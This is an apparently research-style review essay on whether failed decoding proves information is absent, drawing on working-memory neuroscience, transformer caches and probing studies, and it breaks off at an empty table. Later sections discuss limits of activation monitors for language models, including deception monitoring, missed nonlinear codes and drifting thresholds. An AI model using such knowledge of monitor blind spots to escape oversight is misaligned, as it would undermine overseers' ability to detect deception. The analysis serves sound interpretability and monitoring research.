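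The ping therefore probably acts on the neurons that hold the memory. Experiments with sound support this. In *Synchronization patterns reveal neuronal coding of working memory content*, participants remembered one of six sounds. On half the trials, they heard a burst of white noise during the delay. Researchers could decode the remembered sound from auditory cortex recordings more accurately on trials with the burst. Karabay and colleagues also cite earlier work in which sounds used as pings revealed remembered sounds but not remembered sights.

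This result makes it harder to treat pinging as only noise reduction, but it doesn't favour silent storage over an active code. A matching ping would reach the right neurons whether they were already firing or only had altered synapses, and Karabay and colleagues accept that their result fits both accounts.

### Magnetic pulses

Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) perturbs the brain more directly. A coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic field, which induces a current in the cortex beneath. Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of latent working memories with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, used single pulses in the task with two successive cues. A pulse briefly made the unattended item decodable again, but only while the participant might still need it. The renewed decoding was significant at one time point in an experiment with six participants (p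 < 0.005).

Unlike visual pings, the pulse also affected performance. When the unattended item appeared as a false match in the test of the attended one, participants accepted it more often after a pulse. Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed these recordings and found that the magnetic pulse, again unlike visual pings, increased variability between trials, as their model of silent storage predicts. They therefore think that magnetic pulses may recover silent traces even if visual pings do not, though small shifts in the coil's position between trials could also have increased the variability.

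Fulvio and Postle (2020), in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, noted that the comparison between needed and unneeded items was flawed because participants had held the unneeded items in memory for longer by the time they became irrelevant. Fulvio and Postle (2026), in *Effects of TMS on the Decoding and Electrophysiology of Priority in Working Memory*, separated irrelevance from time in memory by adding a task with only one cue, which made the uncued item irrelevant immediately. Twelve participants remembered two items from three categories (faces, words and moving dots). On half the trials, they received a TMS pulse over the right parietal cortex during the delay. Fulvio and Postle then tested whether a decoder could identify which categories the participants had in memory.

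Without a pulse, the uncued item was never decodable in either task. With a pulse, an item the participant might still need became decodable from the time of the pulse, and an irrelevant item about a second later. Irrelevant items had therefore left a recoverable trace, contrary to what Rose and colleagues had found. The timing is uncertain because each time point combines 1.5 seconds of data, so the result "at" the pulse includes activity up to 0.75 seconds after it. Fulvio and Postle suggest that the pulse disrupts the brain's record of which item has priority, and that the unattended item then comes back to mind involuntarily. On this account, the pulse changes the memory it is used to measure.

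The same approach works for sounds. In *Decoding auditory working memory content from EEG aftereffects of auditory-cortical TMS*, Uluç, Daneshzand and colleagues (2024) cued participants to remember one of two sounds for four seconds and delivered a TMS pulse over the left auditory cortex halfway through. They analysed 21 participants with a full-strength pulse and 18 of the same people with a pulse weakened by a 2 cm plastic block. Only the full-strength pulse made the remembered sound decodable, for a few hundred milliseconds, and the uncued sound was never decodable.

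Uluç and colleagues call this strong evidence for silent storage, but the sound they decoded was the one participants were attending to, and attended items usually remain active. Even so, the decoder found no trace of that sound before the pulse. The researchers also describe the remembered content as obscured by much larger background activity, which would also hide a weak active code.

### Silent or merely weak

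The attended item can serve as a positive control for the null before a ping.

| Experiment | Attended item before the impulse | Other item before the impulse | Other item after the impulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolff and colleagues, unattended gratings | Decodable | Not in the original voltage analysis, but decodable from alpha power | Decodable |
| Kandemir and colleagues, uncued colours | Only from alpha power | Neither from voltage nor from alpha power late in the delay | Only from voltage |
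| Fulvio and Postle, magnetic pulse on parietal cortex | Not decodable | Not decodable | Decodable |
| Uluç and colleagues, magnetic pulse on auditory cortex | Not decodable | Not decodable | Not decodable |

Both experiments with magnetic pulses fail this check. The null result for the gratings passes, but a more sensitive analysis then found the unattended item. Only the null result for the uncued colours passes without a later analysis overturning it, and its control, the attended item, was an easy one.

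Suppose a researcher finds nothing before a ping and then decodes the item after it. If the ping is equally likely to succeed with a silent store and with a weak active code, only the earlier null separates the two. It favours silent storage by the inverse of the likelihood ratio of silence,

(1 − f) / (1 − s)

where s is the decoder's sensitivity to a weak active code and f its false-alarm rate. With f at 5% and s at 20%, the factor is 1.2, which is almost no evidence. With s at 90%, it is 9.5. Recording more pings would not change this factor, because it depends only on the measurement taken before them. Implanted signals like those of Liang and colleagues could provide an estimate of s.

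If an item becomes decodable after a ping, information about it must already have been somewhere in the brain when decoding failed, because the ping itself contains none. Correct recall already shows this for the items participants remembered, so the ping adds more for the uncued colours, which nobody had to report.

Defenders of silent storage can still cite the uncued colours, the effects of magnetic pulses, and the evidence that pings act on the neurons that hold the memory. They can no longer cite the unattended gratings as an example of memory without ongoing activity. Opponents can cite the signal in alpha power, two explanations of pinging that don't require a silent store, and the persistent firing that Paluch and colleagues later recorded for unattended images. Barbosa and colleagues still expect synaptic mechanisms to coexist with active codes.

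A ping that fails to reveal an item is no more conclusive than any other failed decoding. The discarded gratings stayed undecodable after the ping, and Wolff and colleagues took this to mean that the brain had cleared them from memory. But the uncued colours, which participants needed just as little, remained in memory. Barbosa and colleagues also describe evidence that an item from one trial can leave a silent trace that lasts into the next. Neurons that held the item fire more synchronously between trials, and a magnetic pulse then changes how strongly the old item biases the next answer. Visual pings between trials had no such effect on behaviour. If these traces are real, they are among the best candidates for silent storage, and visual pings have so far failed to reveal them.

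## Artificial networks whose stored state can be read directly

The dispute over silent memory has lasted partly because nobody can read the synapses of a person who is remembering something. In a simulated network, a researcher can record the strength of every synapse at every moment, then run one decoder on the neurons' firing and another on the synapses.

### Firing and synapses in trained networks

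Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues (2022), in *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity*, started with recordings from a monkey that saw an object, waited one to four seconds and then picked the same object out of several. The monkey was right on about 99% of trials. A linear classifier could identify the object from prefrontal firing for about a second after the object disappeared, and then its accuracy fell towards chance. Another classifier could still tell activity throughout the delay from activity before the object appeared, so the firing had not gone back to normal.

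The researchers then trained about 2,000 recurrent neural networks on the task. The units in these networks feed their outputs back to one another, so activity can outlast the input. In some networks, the connections stayed fixed after training. In others, they also changed briefly during each trial, either by the rule of Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks or by one that depends on the activity of both connected neurons. In the networks with fixed connections, the object could be decoded from the firing throughout the delay. In the networks with changing connections, decoding accuracy from the firing dropped much as it had in the monkey, but accuracy from the connections stayed high. Someone who recorded only the firing of these networks could have concluded that they were forgetting the object.

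Kozachkov and colleagues also call the plastic networks more brain-like, because the rise and fall of their decoding accuracy was closer to the monkey's. This is weaker evidence about the brain, because any network whose firing becomes harder to decode during the delay would tend to match better, including one with a faint or sparse active code. The researchers checked whether the result depended on recording only some of the neurons by decoding from random subsets of each network's units, and the plastic networks still matched better. But in some settings, a stronger penalty on activity during training also made one kind of plastic network more brain-like, so how silent a trained network is may depend partly on how heavily its designers penalise firing.

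Even if a decoder can read the item from the synapses, the network may not use them to respond. To test whether it does, a researcher can run one trial with item A and another with item B until the end of the delay, then continue with the firing from the first trial and the synaptic state from the second. If the response matches B, the network relied on its synapses. This is activation patching applied to a recurrent network, and nobody can do it in a living brain. Kozachkov and colleagues instead deleted connections at random. The plastic networks still performed well with up to half of their connections gone, while the fixed networks got much worse after losing 10–20%. This test measures robustness but can't show where the item was stored, because deleting a connection disrupts both the firing and the synaptic memory.

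### Holding a memory and working on it

Networks with plastic synapses can store information in both their synapses and persistent activity, and the task affects the balance. *Adaptation supports short-term memory in a visual change detection task* summarises this finding, which Masse and colleagues published in 2019. Their networks were more likely to use persistent activity when they had to manipulate the remembered information than when they only had to keep it. Rotating a remembered direction by 90 degrees is an example of manipulation.

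The neuroscientist Wang argues from this difference that synaptic facilitation suits passive storage but not working memory, which also involves manipulating information without outside input. A strengthened synapse affects what happens when neurons fire, but it can't transform an item while they are quiet. As Stokes and colleagues pointed out, though, the altered synapses that hold a silent item can still turn the next stimulus into the right response.

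If this tendency holds more widely, a decoder's sensitivity depends on whether the network is only storing an item or actively using it. Failure to decode the item would be weaker evidence of absence during storage than during use. An evaluator who measured sensitivity only during use would therefore overestimate the strength of that evidence during storage.

### A simulation of memory for unseen targets

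Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, used a simulation to explain how people can remember the position of a square they report not seeing. In their experiment, they flashed a faint square at one of 20 positions on a circle, then showed a mask that made it hard to see. Up to four seconds later, 17 participants named the position, guessing if they had to, and rated how clearly they had seen the square. When they reported seeing nothing, they still named the exact position on 22.4% of trials, compared with 5% expected by chance. Magnetic recordings of brain activity (MEG) from 13 of them reflected the position of unseen squares for about the first half-second, but showed no significant sign of it during the delay.

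Trübutschek and colleagues analysed the recordings in two ways, and the null result from the first is more informative. The first analysis correlated the signal at individual sensors with the square's position, and it detected at least the initial signal from unseen squares. The second combined many sensors in a decoder, which never detected the position of unseen squares, even in the first half-second when the information was there, so its failure during the delay is almost no evidence that the information was absent. They acknowledge that they had few unseen trials and may have missed some activity.

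Their simulation is a ring of model neurons, each tuned to one direction, with synapses that follow the rule of Mongillo and colleagues. A brief input marks the target, a mask then drives all the neurons equally, and three seconds later a weak, unspecific pulse prompts recall. If the mask is weak, the neurons tuned to the target burst spontaneously during the delay. If the mask is stronger than a critical value, they stay quiet until the recall pulse reactivates them. With added noise and a mask near that value, 2,035 of 4,000 runs had spontaneous bursts and the rest had none. In both groups, the responses clustered around the true position.

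In the quiet runs, the network kept the position in its synapses, and a decoder applied to its firing would have found little or nothing during the delay. This storage lasts longer when the synapses recover more slowly. The simulation used a time constant of 4 seconds, so a synapse that receives no spikes keeps e^(−3/4), or 47%, of its extra release probability after three seconds. With the 2008 model's time constant of 1.5 seconds, it would keep only 14%. Silent storage could explain the participants' guesses if the relevant synapses recover slowly enough, but the simulation can't establish that they do.

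### The cache as a transformer's stored state

Transformers also divide into momentary activity and a stored state. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, describe text generation in a form that, with the symbols changed, reads

(Cₜ, rₜ) = f(Cₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Pr(xₜ₊₁) = softmax(g(rₜ))

where xₜ is the current token, Cₜ is the key-value cache for all tokens so far, and rₜ is the residual stream after the last layer at the current position. The function g gives each possible next token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The cache is the memory, and rₜ summarises the computation for the current step.

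Pakniyat (2026) analyses language models using control theory and proves that the cache is an exact internal state. A model that has the cache and the next token computes the same output as one that reads the whole text again. The proof relies on each position attending only to itself and earlier positions, and on every other operation working on one position at a time. A new token therefore adds entries to the cache but can't change the activations at any earlier position, in any layer, or the keys and values computed from them.

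In Stokes's framework, activity at one moment feeds directly into activity at the next. The equations above have no such path, since rₜ₋₁ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. The activations at the current token reflect earlier text only through what the model retrieves from the cache while processing that token. Persistent firing has no direct counterpart in a transformer, although a model could imitate it by retrieving the same content at every token. It is therefore normal for a stored fact to leave a transformer's current activations almost unchanged, and this needs no special mechanism.

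Suppose a text mentions early on that a coin is in the red box, or in another version the blue box, and one attention head can retrieve this. Let the value it retrieves be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose also that the head can attend to 100 other positions, each with a value of 0 and a match score of 0. If the current query matches the stored key with score s, the head gives the fact the weight

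w = eˢ / (eˢ + 100)

and adds +w or −w to the current residual stream. A probe there also picks up variation from everything else the model is computing, which we can treat as noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Current token | Match score s | Amount added | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word in an unrelated sentence | −5 | ±0.00007 | 0.5004 |
| The end of "Which box is the coin in?" | 10 | ±0.995 | 1.00 |

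The softmax function never gives a weight of exactly zero, so a faint trace of the fact remains at the unrelated word. A researcher would need more than eight million test texts of each kind to detect this trace with 80% power, even with the best possible probe direction. A real model has many heads and layers, and any of them might retrieve the fact earlier.

Qin and colleagues showed that models answer from such entries. They identified a small set of cached pairs that link names to positions in a family tree. In a prompt where Alice has a daughter called Beth, they replaced the values that retrieve Alice's name with values from a prompt about a woman called Daisy. The model still named Beth as Alice's daughter, but it named Daisy as Beth's mother. The edit affected only questions that retrieved the changed values, so a researcher who had asked only for Alice's daughter would have wrongly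 concluded that those values did nothing.

### How a cache differs from a synapse

The most important difference from the brain is that an operator can record a transformer's whole cache. Neuroscientists can hardly measure synapses during a memory task, so a memory held there is hidden from them in practice. A fact that is "silent" in the transformer activations a monitor reads is still present in others it could read. Since the residual stream determines the cache, a monitor that reads the stream at every layer and position will not miss a stored fact because of its location, but it may still miss one because it cannot decode the format.

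False alarms accumulate when a monitor reads every position, as they do over repeated readings. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per position, a monitor that reads 1,000 independent positions would flag 63% of harmless texts unless the operator raised the threshold. A monitor that reads only the current token avoids this problem, but it can detect a fact only if the model retrieves it.

Cached entries also last longer than synaptic traces, which fade within seconds unless new bursts refresh them. A cached entry stays the same until the operator deletes it or the text exceeds the model's context window. In the synaptic models, any input that excites the whole network can bring back the memory, but an attention head needs a query that matches the stored key. A neutral stimulus like the bull's-eye in the human experiments may therefore retrieve nothing, so it may be better to append a relevant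 question.

Recalling an item makes neurons fire, which changes the synapse again, but reading a cached entry leaves it unchanged. Oomerjee and colleagues removed this difference by adding a second network that rewrites recent and recently used cache entries after each step of reasoning, modeled on how the brain can alter a memory when recalling it. The change improved results on some mathematics tests by up to 6.6 percentage points. A reading taken when an entry was first written may no longer describe it, so a monitor of such a model has to read the cache again after each rewrite.

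Much of what a probe finds in the cache may have no effect on the output. Oomerjee and colleagues argue that ordinary training encourages a model to keep input details that it will not need for later predictions.

### Values the model has not computed yet

Even a perfect reading of the cache can't reveal a value that the model hasn't computed. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied when this computation happens. They gave language models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", along with three worked examples with the steps written out. For each variable, they trained a linear probe at every layer and token position on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others.

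With Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe at any position in the problem text predicted B correctly 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9% of the time. Once the model was writing its reasoning, accuracy reached at least 97% for both, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Five of the nine models tested had the same accuracy for A in the problem text, 17.8%, which is probably what a probe gets by always guessing the most common digit. When the problem stated the digit, as in "B = 2", the probes predicted B correctly every time, although reading a stated digit is easier than reading the result of a sum.

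Patching supports the view that the model works out the answer while writing. The researchers replaced activations with those from another problem and checked whether the model's next number changed to match. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the activations over "B = 2 + 3" in the problem had almost no effect on the value the model later wrote for B, but replacing them over the same equation in the written reasoning did change it. In some other models, replacing activations over the problem text had a weak effect. The early null for A therefore probably means that the model had everything it needed to derive the value but hadn't yet done so. The result for B is less clear because 50.5% is well above guessing. The model may have computed B on some problems, or the probe may have used a partial clue, such as the rough size of the result.

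An earlier version of the study, *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024), reported instead that models solve one-step problems before they start writing.

| Variable | Best probe before the reasoning, 2024 version | Best probe before the reasoning, 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| B = 2 + 3 | 99.7% | 50.5% |
| A = 1 + B | 54.7% | 17.9% |

Both rows are for Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of problem. The 2026 version added a rule that no arithmetic expression could appear in both the training and the test problems, which probably explains most of the drop. Only 110 sums and differences of two digits have a one-digit result, so without the rule, each could appear dozens of times in a probe's training data. The probe could then learn to recognise "2 + 3" in the activations and output 5, even if the model had never added the numbers. Early probe accuracy for the result of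 an irrelevant third equation also fell, from 99.1% to 43.7%. The researchers had concluded in 2024 that models compute everything and then ignore what they don't need, but after this drop they suggested in 2026 that models may skip unneeded values.

The 2024 version also included a patching experiment. The researchers changed the last digit of the problem and copied the resulting activations into the original run, which always changed the final answer. This seemed to confirm the early computation, but the copied positions included the changed digit itself, so the model could have received a new number to add rather than a finished sum. When the researchers forced the model to keep the original written reasoning, the final answer never changed, so any influence from the problem text passed through the written steps.

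How much a model computes in advance also depends on whether it is prompted to write out its steps. In the 2026 study, when the worked examples gave only the final answer, Qwen2.5-7B solved 77.8% of the problems. The best early probe identified A correctly 40.8% of the time, up from 17.9%, and B 69.1% of the time. A null result from a model that reasons in writing may therefore not apply to the same model when it has to answer immediately. Even with written reasoning, a null result holds only briefly, since the model may compute the value within a few dozen tokens.

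### A number the model never chose

In some cases, the variable can't even be derived from the model's state. Suppose a user asks a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without writing it down, and the model replies only "Ready". By Pakniyat's result, the cache depends only on the text so far, so repeating the conversation word for word produces the same cache every time, apart from rounding errors. If the user then asks for the number, and the model answers 7 in 60% of runs and 4 in the rest, no decoder that reads the cache before the question can predict the answer more than 60% of the time, because its input is the same in every run.

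The choice between 7 and 4 happens when the software draws the answer at random from the model's probabilities. Before that, the model was more likely to answer 7 than 4, which a decoder might recover, but it had not settled on a number. A probe that finds no chosen number at that stage is therefore correct. This argument doesn't apply if the model gives the same answer in every run, since it may then have chosen the number early or worked it out only when asked. It also doesn't apply if the model first wrote the number in reasoning hidden from the user, because the text would then differ between runs and the number would be in the cache.

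## Experiments in which interventions find what linear probes miss

Activation patching can show that a network uses activations from which a probe recovered little information. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang applied it to a 12-layer vision transformer. They had fine-tuned the model to count from 1 to 10 black squares and rectangles on an empty background, until it made no mistakes on training or test images. A vision transformer represents each square patch of an image by a token. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the others, and the model bases its answer on CLS.

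Their patching experiment used two images. The first contains a square and a rectangle, so the model answers 2. The second is the same image without the rectangle, so the model answers 1. They ran the model on both, copied the activations of chosen tokens at one layer from one run into the other, and measured how strongly the model then favoured 2 over 1. They repeated this at every layer and in both directions.

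| Activations copied | Layers at which the copy changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The patches where the rectangle is present or missing | Early |
| The square, which is in both images | Middle |
| CLS | Final |

Copying the square's activations from the two-object run changed the answer from 1 to 2, and copying them the other way changed it from 2 to 1. This is surprising because the square looks the same in both images, so copying its activations adds no visible object. Linear probes for the count recovered little from object tokens in these middle layers. In the final layers, the probes reached over 90% accuracy, but copying the object tokens' activations there no longer affected the answer.

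A lack of data might partly explain the weak probe results. Each probe had to fit about 7,700 parameters from about 750 training images, and the object tokens came from random positions and both shapes. A probe on CLS passed 90% in the middle layers with the same number of images, but CLS is a single token with a fixed role, so it is an easier case.

### The count or a step towards it

The copied activations evidently contain information about the rest of the image that the model uses. That information may not be the count, because removing the rectangle also changes whether there is another shape besides the square, and where it is.

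Tests with more objects suggest that the signal is not a complete count. When Huang and Chang copied the rectangle's middle-layer activations into an image containing only the rectangle, the model's answer rose to 2, whether the source image had three objects or four. If the model simply read a count from these activations, it should have answered 3 or 4. The activations may instead indicate that other objects exist, or hold part of a count that the model completes later. They could still hold a full count, because the unreplaced tokens came from a one-object image and the model may have averaged the conflicting signals.

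If the tokens hold the count, the probe missed a stored variable. If they hold only an intermediate signal, the probe's failure correctly indicates that the count is absent, but it would be wrong to infer that these tokens play no part in counting. A researcher could test this by training probes for the alternatives, such as whether the image contains a second object. They could also copy activations between images that have the same count but different layouts, which would leave the answer unchanged if the activations carried only the count.

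### Othello and the choice of variable

The best-known misleading linear probe tested for a different variable from the one the network used. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million random games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's black and white discs. The training data contained only lists of moves, but the model's top prediction was illegal just 0.01% of the time.

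"Emergent World Representations" tested whether a network trained to predict Othello moves tracked the board, by training probes to classify every square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the roughly 27% for a network with random weights. Small neural-network probes had error rates as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but above 25% on the random one.

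Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe classified one square as a different colour. Measured against the altered board, the model's new predictions had an average of 0.12 wrong or missing moves per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. This worked even for boards that no legal game can produce. They concluded that the model used a nonlinear representation of the board.

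In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled the discs as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move. Linear probe accuracy on the same model rose from 75% to as much as 99.6%. Adding a single vector to the activations at each layer was enough to flip a disc, with 0.10 errors per position.

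The relabelling works because colour is a product of two factors, whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player, like y = ab in the two-activation example. A linear probe for colour fails because turns alternate, but one trained only on positions where black is to move should succeed.

Even the 75% accuracy overstates what the linear probes had learned about colour. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on about 76% of squares (0.53 + 0.47/2).

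The original finding that colour has no simple linear code was therefore correct, but it did not show that the board has no such code. An operator could make the same mistake by monitoring for a category that people find natural when the model divides cases differently. The nonlinear probe prevented the worse error of concluding that the Othello model did not track the board at all. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) has since found the board layout in seven language models trained on the game.

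But the board representation doesn't explain every move. In late-game positions, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model also has simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. If so, a failed board probe at that layer is weak evidence that the model can't yet choose a move.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) describes a similar problem in a transformer trained on Sudoku, which filled in 97.5% of unseen puzzles correctly. Linear probes for the digit in each cell never exceeded 80% accuracy, but probes for whether a row, column or box already contained a given digit were perfect in the middle layers. When the researchers edited the activations along these probes' directions to indicate that the digit the model was about to place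 was already there, the model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

A probe with a fixed threshold can also miss a variable that is still decodable. Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their probes at the point where the clues end and applied them unchanged as the model filled the grid. The share of completely correct readings fell towards zero, although the AUROC in the middle layers stayed at 1.0. Digits had become much more common in every row, column and box than in the training data, so the old thresholds no longer fitted. A monitor calibrated at the start of a long task could fail in the same way.

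### Sequences stored by magnitude

Relabelling would not have helped with the networks in Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks to read up to nine tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. These networks carry a single vector from step to step and use gates to control how much of each input enters it.

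The smallest networks gave every position the same directions and distinguished positions by scale. The first token enters the vector at full strength, the second more weakly, and so on. A version with one activation and three tokens, each +1 or −1, shows the principle:

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃

The sign of h gives x₁. Subtracting x₁ leaves a remainder whose sign gives x₂, and subtracting 0.4x₂ from that leaves one whose sign gives x₃. A linear probe can only rank cases by h. Its AUROC is 1 for the first token, 0.75 for the second and 0.625 for the third, halving its distance from chance at each position. The network subtracts as it goes, because it receives each token it produces as its next input. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since a reader has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

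They compared several readers of the vector once the network had processed the whole sequence. They also tried to replace stored tokens in two ways, by swapping linear subspaces and by adding the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position.

| | 64 activations | 128 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Small neural-network probe | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
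| Probe that peels off one token at a time | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swapping subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Replacing a token at its scale | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The networks with 64 activations repeated 97% of sequences perfectly, so they had stored the information that the first two probes missed. Csordás and colleagues also trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs during the repetition. These networks could not use the peeling method, and a linear probe scored 0.89 on them, which makes them a good positive control for the probe failure.

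The score of 0.01 probably understates what the linear probe could decode. It appears to be the share of whole sequences decoded correctly, because guessing single tokens would already give 0.03. A probe that got each token right 45% of the time would get all six tokens in a sequence right less than 1% of the time. The first token, which dominates the vector, should be fairly easy to decode.

Replacing tokens by scale, the intervention in the last row, also worked in the largest networks, which stored each position in its own subspace. Its success alone therefore does not show that a network uses a magnitude code. The evidence for a magnitude code in the small networks is that this intervention worked and the linear swaps failed.

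Later work has grouped this code with related ones. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) trained recurrent networks to copy or reverse six-token sequences. Linear probes did worse at some positions in the gated networks, although the networks made no mistakes. Zhang and McCoy built an artificial state for each sequence by adding one fixed vector for each token-position pair in it. When they gave these states to the networks' decoders in place of the real ones, the output was correct 99.97% of the time on average. A linear probe can therefore fail even when a state is a simple sum of vectors for its contents, because those vectors overlap too much for a weighted sum to separate them.

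Nobody has shown that large language models store sequences this way. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, looked for information in the length of activation vectors in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes that saw only the length were near chance at predicting truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, while probes that saw only the direction did about as well as probes that saw both. This is evidence that the models don't encode those concepts simply as magnitude. It is weaker evidence against onion representations, which add together several tokens at different scales and need not change the total length consistently.

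The length of an activation vector can also affect a model more than probe accuracy suggests. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), a probe could identify a word's part of speech 81.6% of the time from direction alone and 29.7% of the time from length alone. Yet disturbing the length damaged the model's handling of syntax more than disturbing the direction by the same amount. This doesn't prove that length stores syntax, since changing the length may disrupt how the model processes what the direction stores.

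### Probe scores and grammatical skill

If probe scores reliably tracked what models can do, a low score would be evidence that a model lacks a skill. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested whether probe scores track syntactic ability in 32 open-weight models. They trained three kinds of probe to recover which words in a sentence depend on which. Then, on 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, they measured how often each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one.

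None of the three probe scores significantly predicted overall grammatical accuracy (p = 0.117, 0.157 and 0.998). Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to was significantly related to probe scores, and only for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues distrust even that result, because a control probe trained on word-vector similarity instead of syntax significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms.

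The null result from the comparison across models is only weak evidence that there is no relation. With 32 models, the comparison had 80% power to detect only correlations of about 0.48 or more. The result for the first probe implies a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.08 to 0.57, so a fairly strong relation remains possible.

The comparison within models is stronger evidence against the probes. Agarwal and colleagues took four difficult sets of sentences and checked whether the probe found the grammatical link that the right choice seemed to depend on. In three of the sets, the probe's success matched the model's in only 40–60% of cases for most models, so probing for these links gave little indication of which sentences a model would get right. The researchers did not intervene on the activations, so the models may use the same links in a form the probes misread,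 or may choose correctly in some other way.

### Nulls that may be correct

Weak decoding does sometimes accompany poor performance. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) examines Mamba, a type of language model that compresses earlier text into a recurrent state of fixed size instead of keeping a growing cache. Mamba had to retrieve an entry from a list, and in the version of the task where it was less accurate, probes also recovered the target less well and only from later layers. The paper concludes that Mamba had failed to store the target properly, not that it had failed to retrieve a stored target. This inference is stronger than it would be for a transformer probed at one token, because nearly all the information Mamba retains has to pass through the state that the probes read.

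An experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, produced a null result that is harder to interpret. The model read about 4,000 simulated sessions on a login page, where three failed attempts lock the account. The third failure produces the same error message as the first two, so a reader has to count the failures to tell that the account is locked. A linear probe identified the session's state, out of six possibilities, 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a predictor that used only the words in the transcript. In sessions where the order of events decided the outcome, the probe reached 80.8%, while no method that ignores order could exceed 60.4%.

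The model was evidently tracking the protocol, and the probe could decode much of what it tracked. But in the order-dependent sessions, the probe distinguished "two failures" from "locked" only 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better. Stating the rules in the prompt raised this to 56%.

The experimenters trained two new probes on separate halves of the data to test whether the model held a wrong count or no count at all. The new probes agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe had got wrong. If the activations had contained a consistent but mistaken count, both probes should have found it. The experimenters concluded that the model does not store the count.

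That is plausible, but the test can't distinguish a missing count from one encoded nonlinearly. If the count were a product of two activations, two linear probes would also fit mostly noise and disagree. The probes also read only the current position, while the failed attempts remain in the cache, where the model could count them when it has to act. The change in accuracy over time is weak evidence for this. Right after the last failed attempt, the probe correctly classified 82% of "two failures" cases and 59% of "locked" ones. After five to eight uneventful turns, it labelled almost every case "locked", so it correctly classified only 10% of the "two failures" cases. Some information may have been readable at the current position at first and then disappeared from it, but the simpler explanation is that the probe partly relied on the time since the last failure.

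Observing the model's behaviour could settle much of this, but the model only read the sessions and never had to act in them. If it kept trying to log in to locked accounts as often as to accounts with two failures, the null result would match its behaviour.

Another test would be to intervene on the activations, but interventions can miss information too. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that when three vision-language models answered wrongly, the correct answer was often decodable from their middle layers. Copying activations at those layers did not flip the models' answers, except at one attention head in one model. The study suggests that later layers may use the signal only when their own state matches it, which patching one layer does not ensure. An intervention can also change activations along the wrong direction. In *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), probes fitted without a penalty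 on large weights decoded their target, but changing the activations along their directions did not have the expected effect. When the penalty was chosen for its success in interventions, the probes mostly found directions that did have that effect.

### How common such cases are

Most of the networks in which an intervention found information that a probe had missed were small and trained on artificial tasks. The Othello model had 512 activations per position, and the recurrent networks with the clearest magnitude code had 48 or 64. The researchers also knew from the task which variable the network needed, and could label it without error. Someone monitoring a language model for deception has neither advantage, so the published cases could be a poor guide to how often such a monitor misses information.

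*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 papers with examples that support the hypothesis and six with counterexamples. These counts don't show how common linear representations are, because researchers choose which features to study and are more likely to report a representation that they can find. Lee and colleagues also stress that a result holds only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. One study in their list found linear representations for relations whose terms often appear together in training text, such as countries and their capitals, but none for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. It is unknown whether the models represent the rarer relations in another form.

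A linear probe can still decode several of the counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction represents the day, but a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear classifier can identify it. Magnitude codes are a more serious problem, though in the networks that Csordás and colleagues trained, linear codes replaced them as network size increased. A large language model has far more activations than any of those networks, but it also has far more features to fit into them. Csordás and colleagues think that this pressure could produce similar codes in transformers, but they did not test any.

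## What a refitted or stronger probe recovers after the first one fails

When a probe fails, a researcher can change one part of the probing setup at a time and see which change makes the variable decodable again. Fel and colleagues organise such tests into five levels. The first uses a linear probe fitted before the model is trained further. The next four allow changes, in order, to the probe's direction, its type, the layer it reads, and the model it reads from.

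| Reader | What we can conclude if it fails | Where the variable may still be |
|---|---|---|
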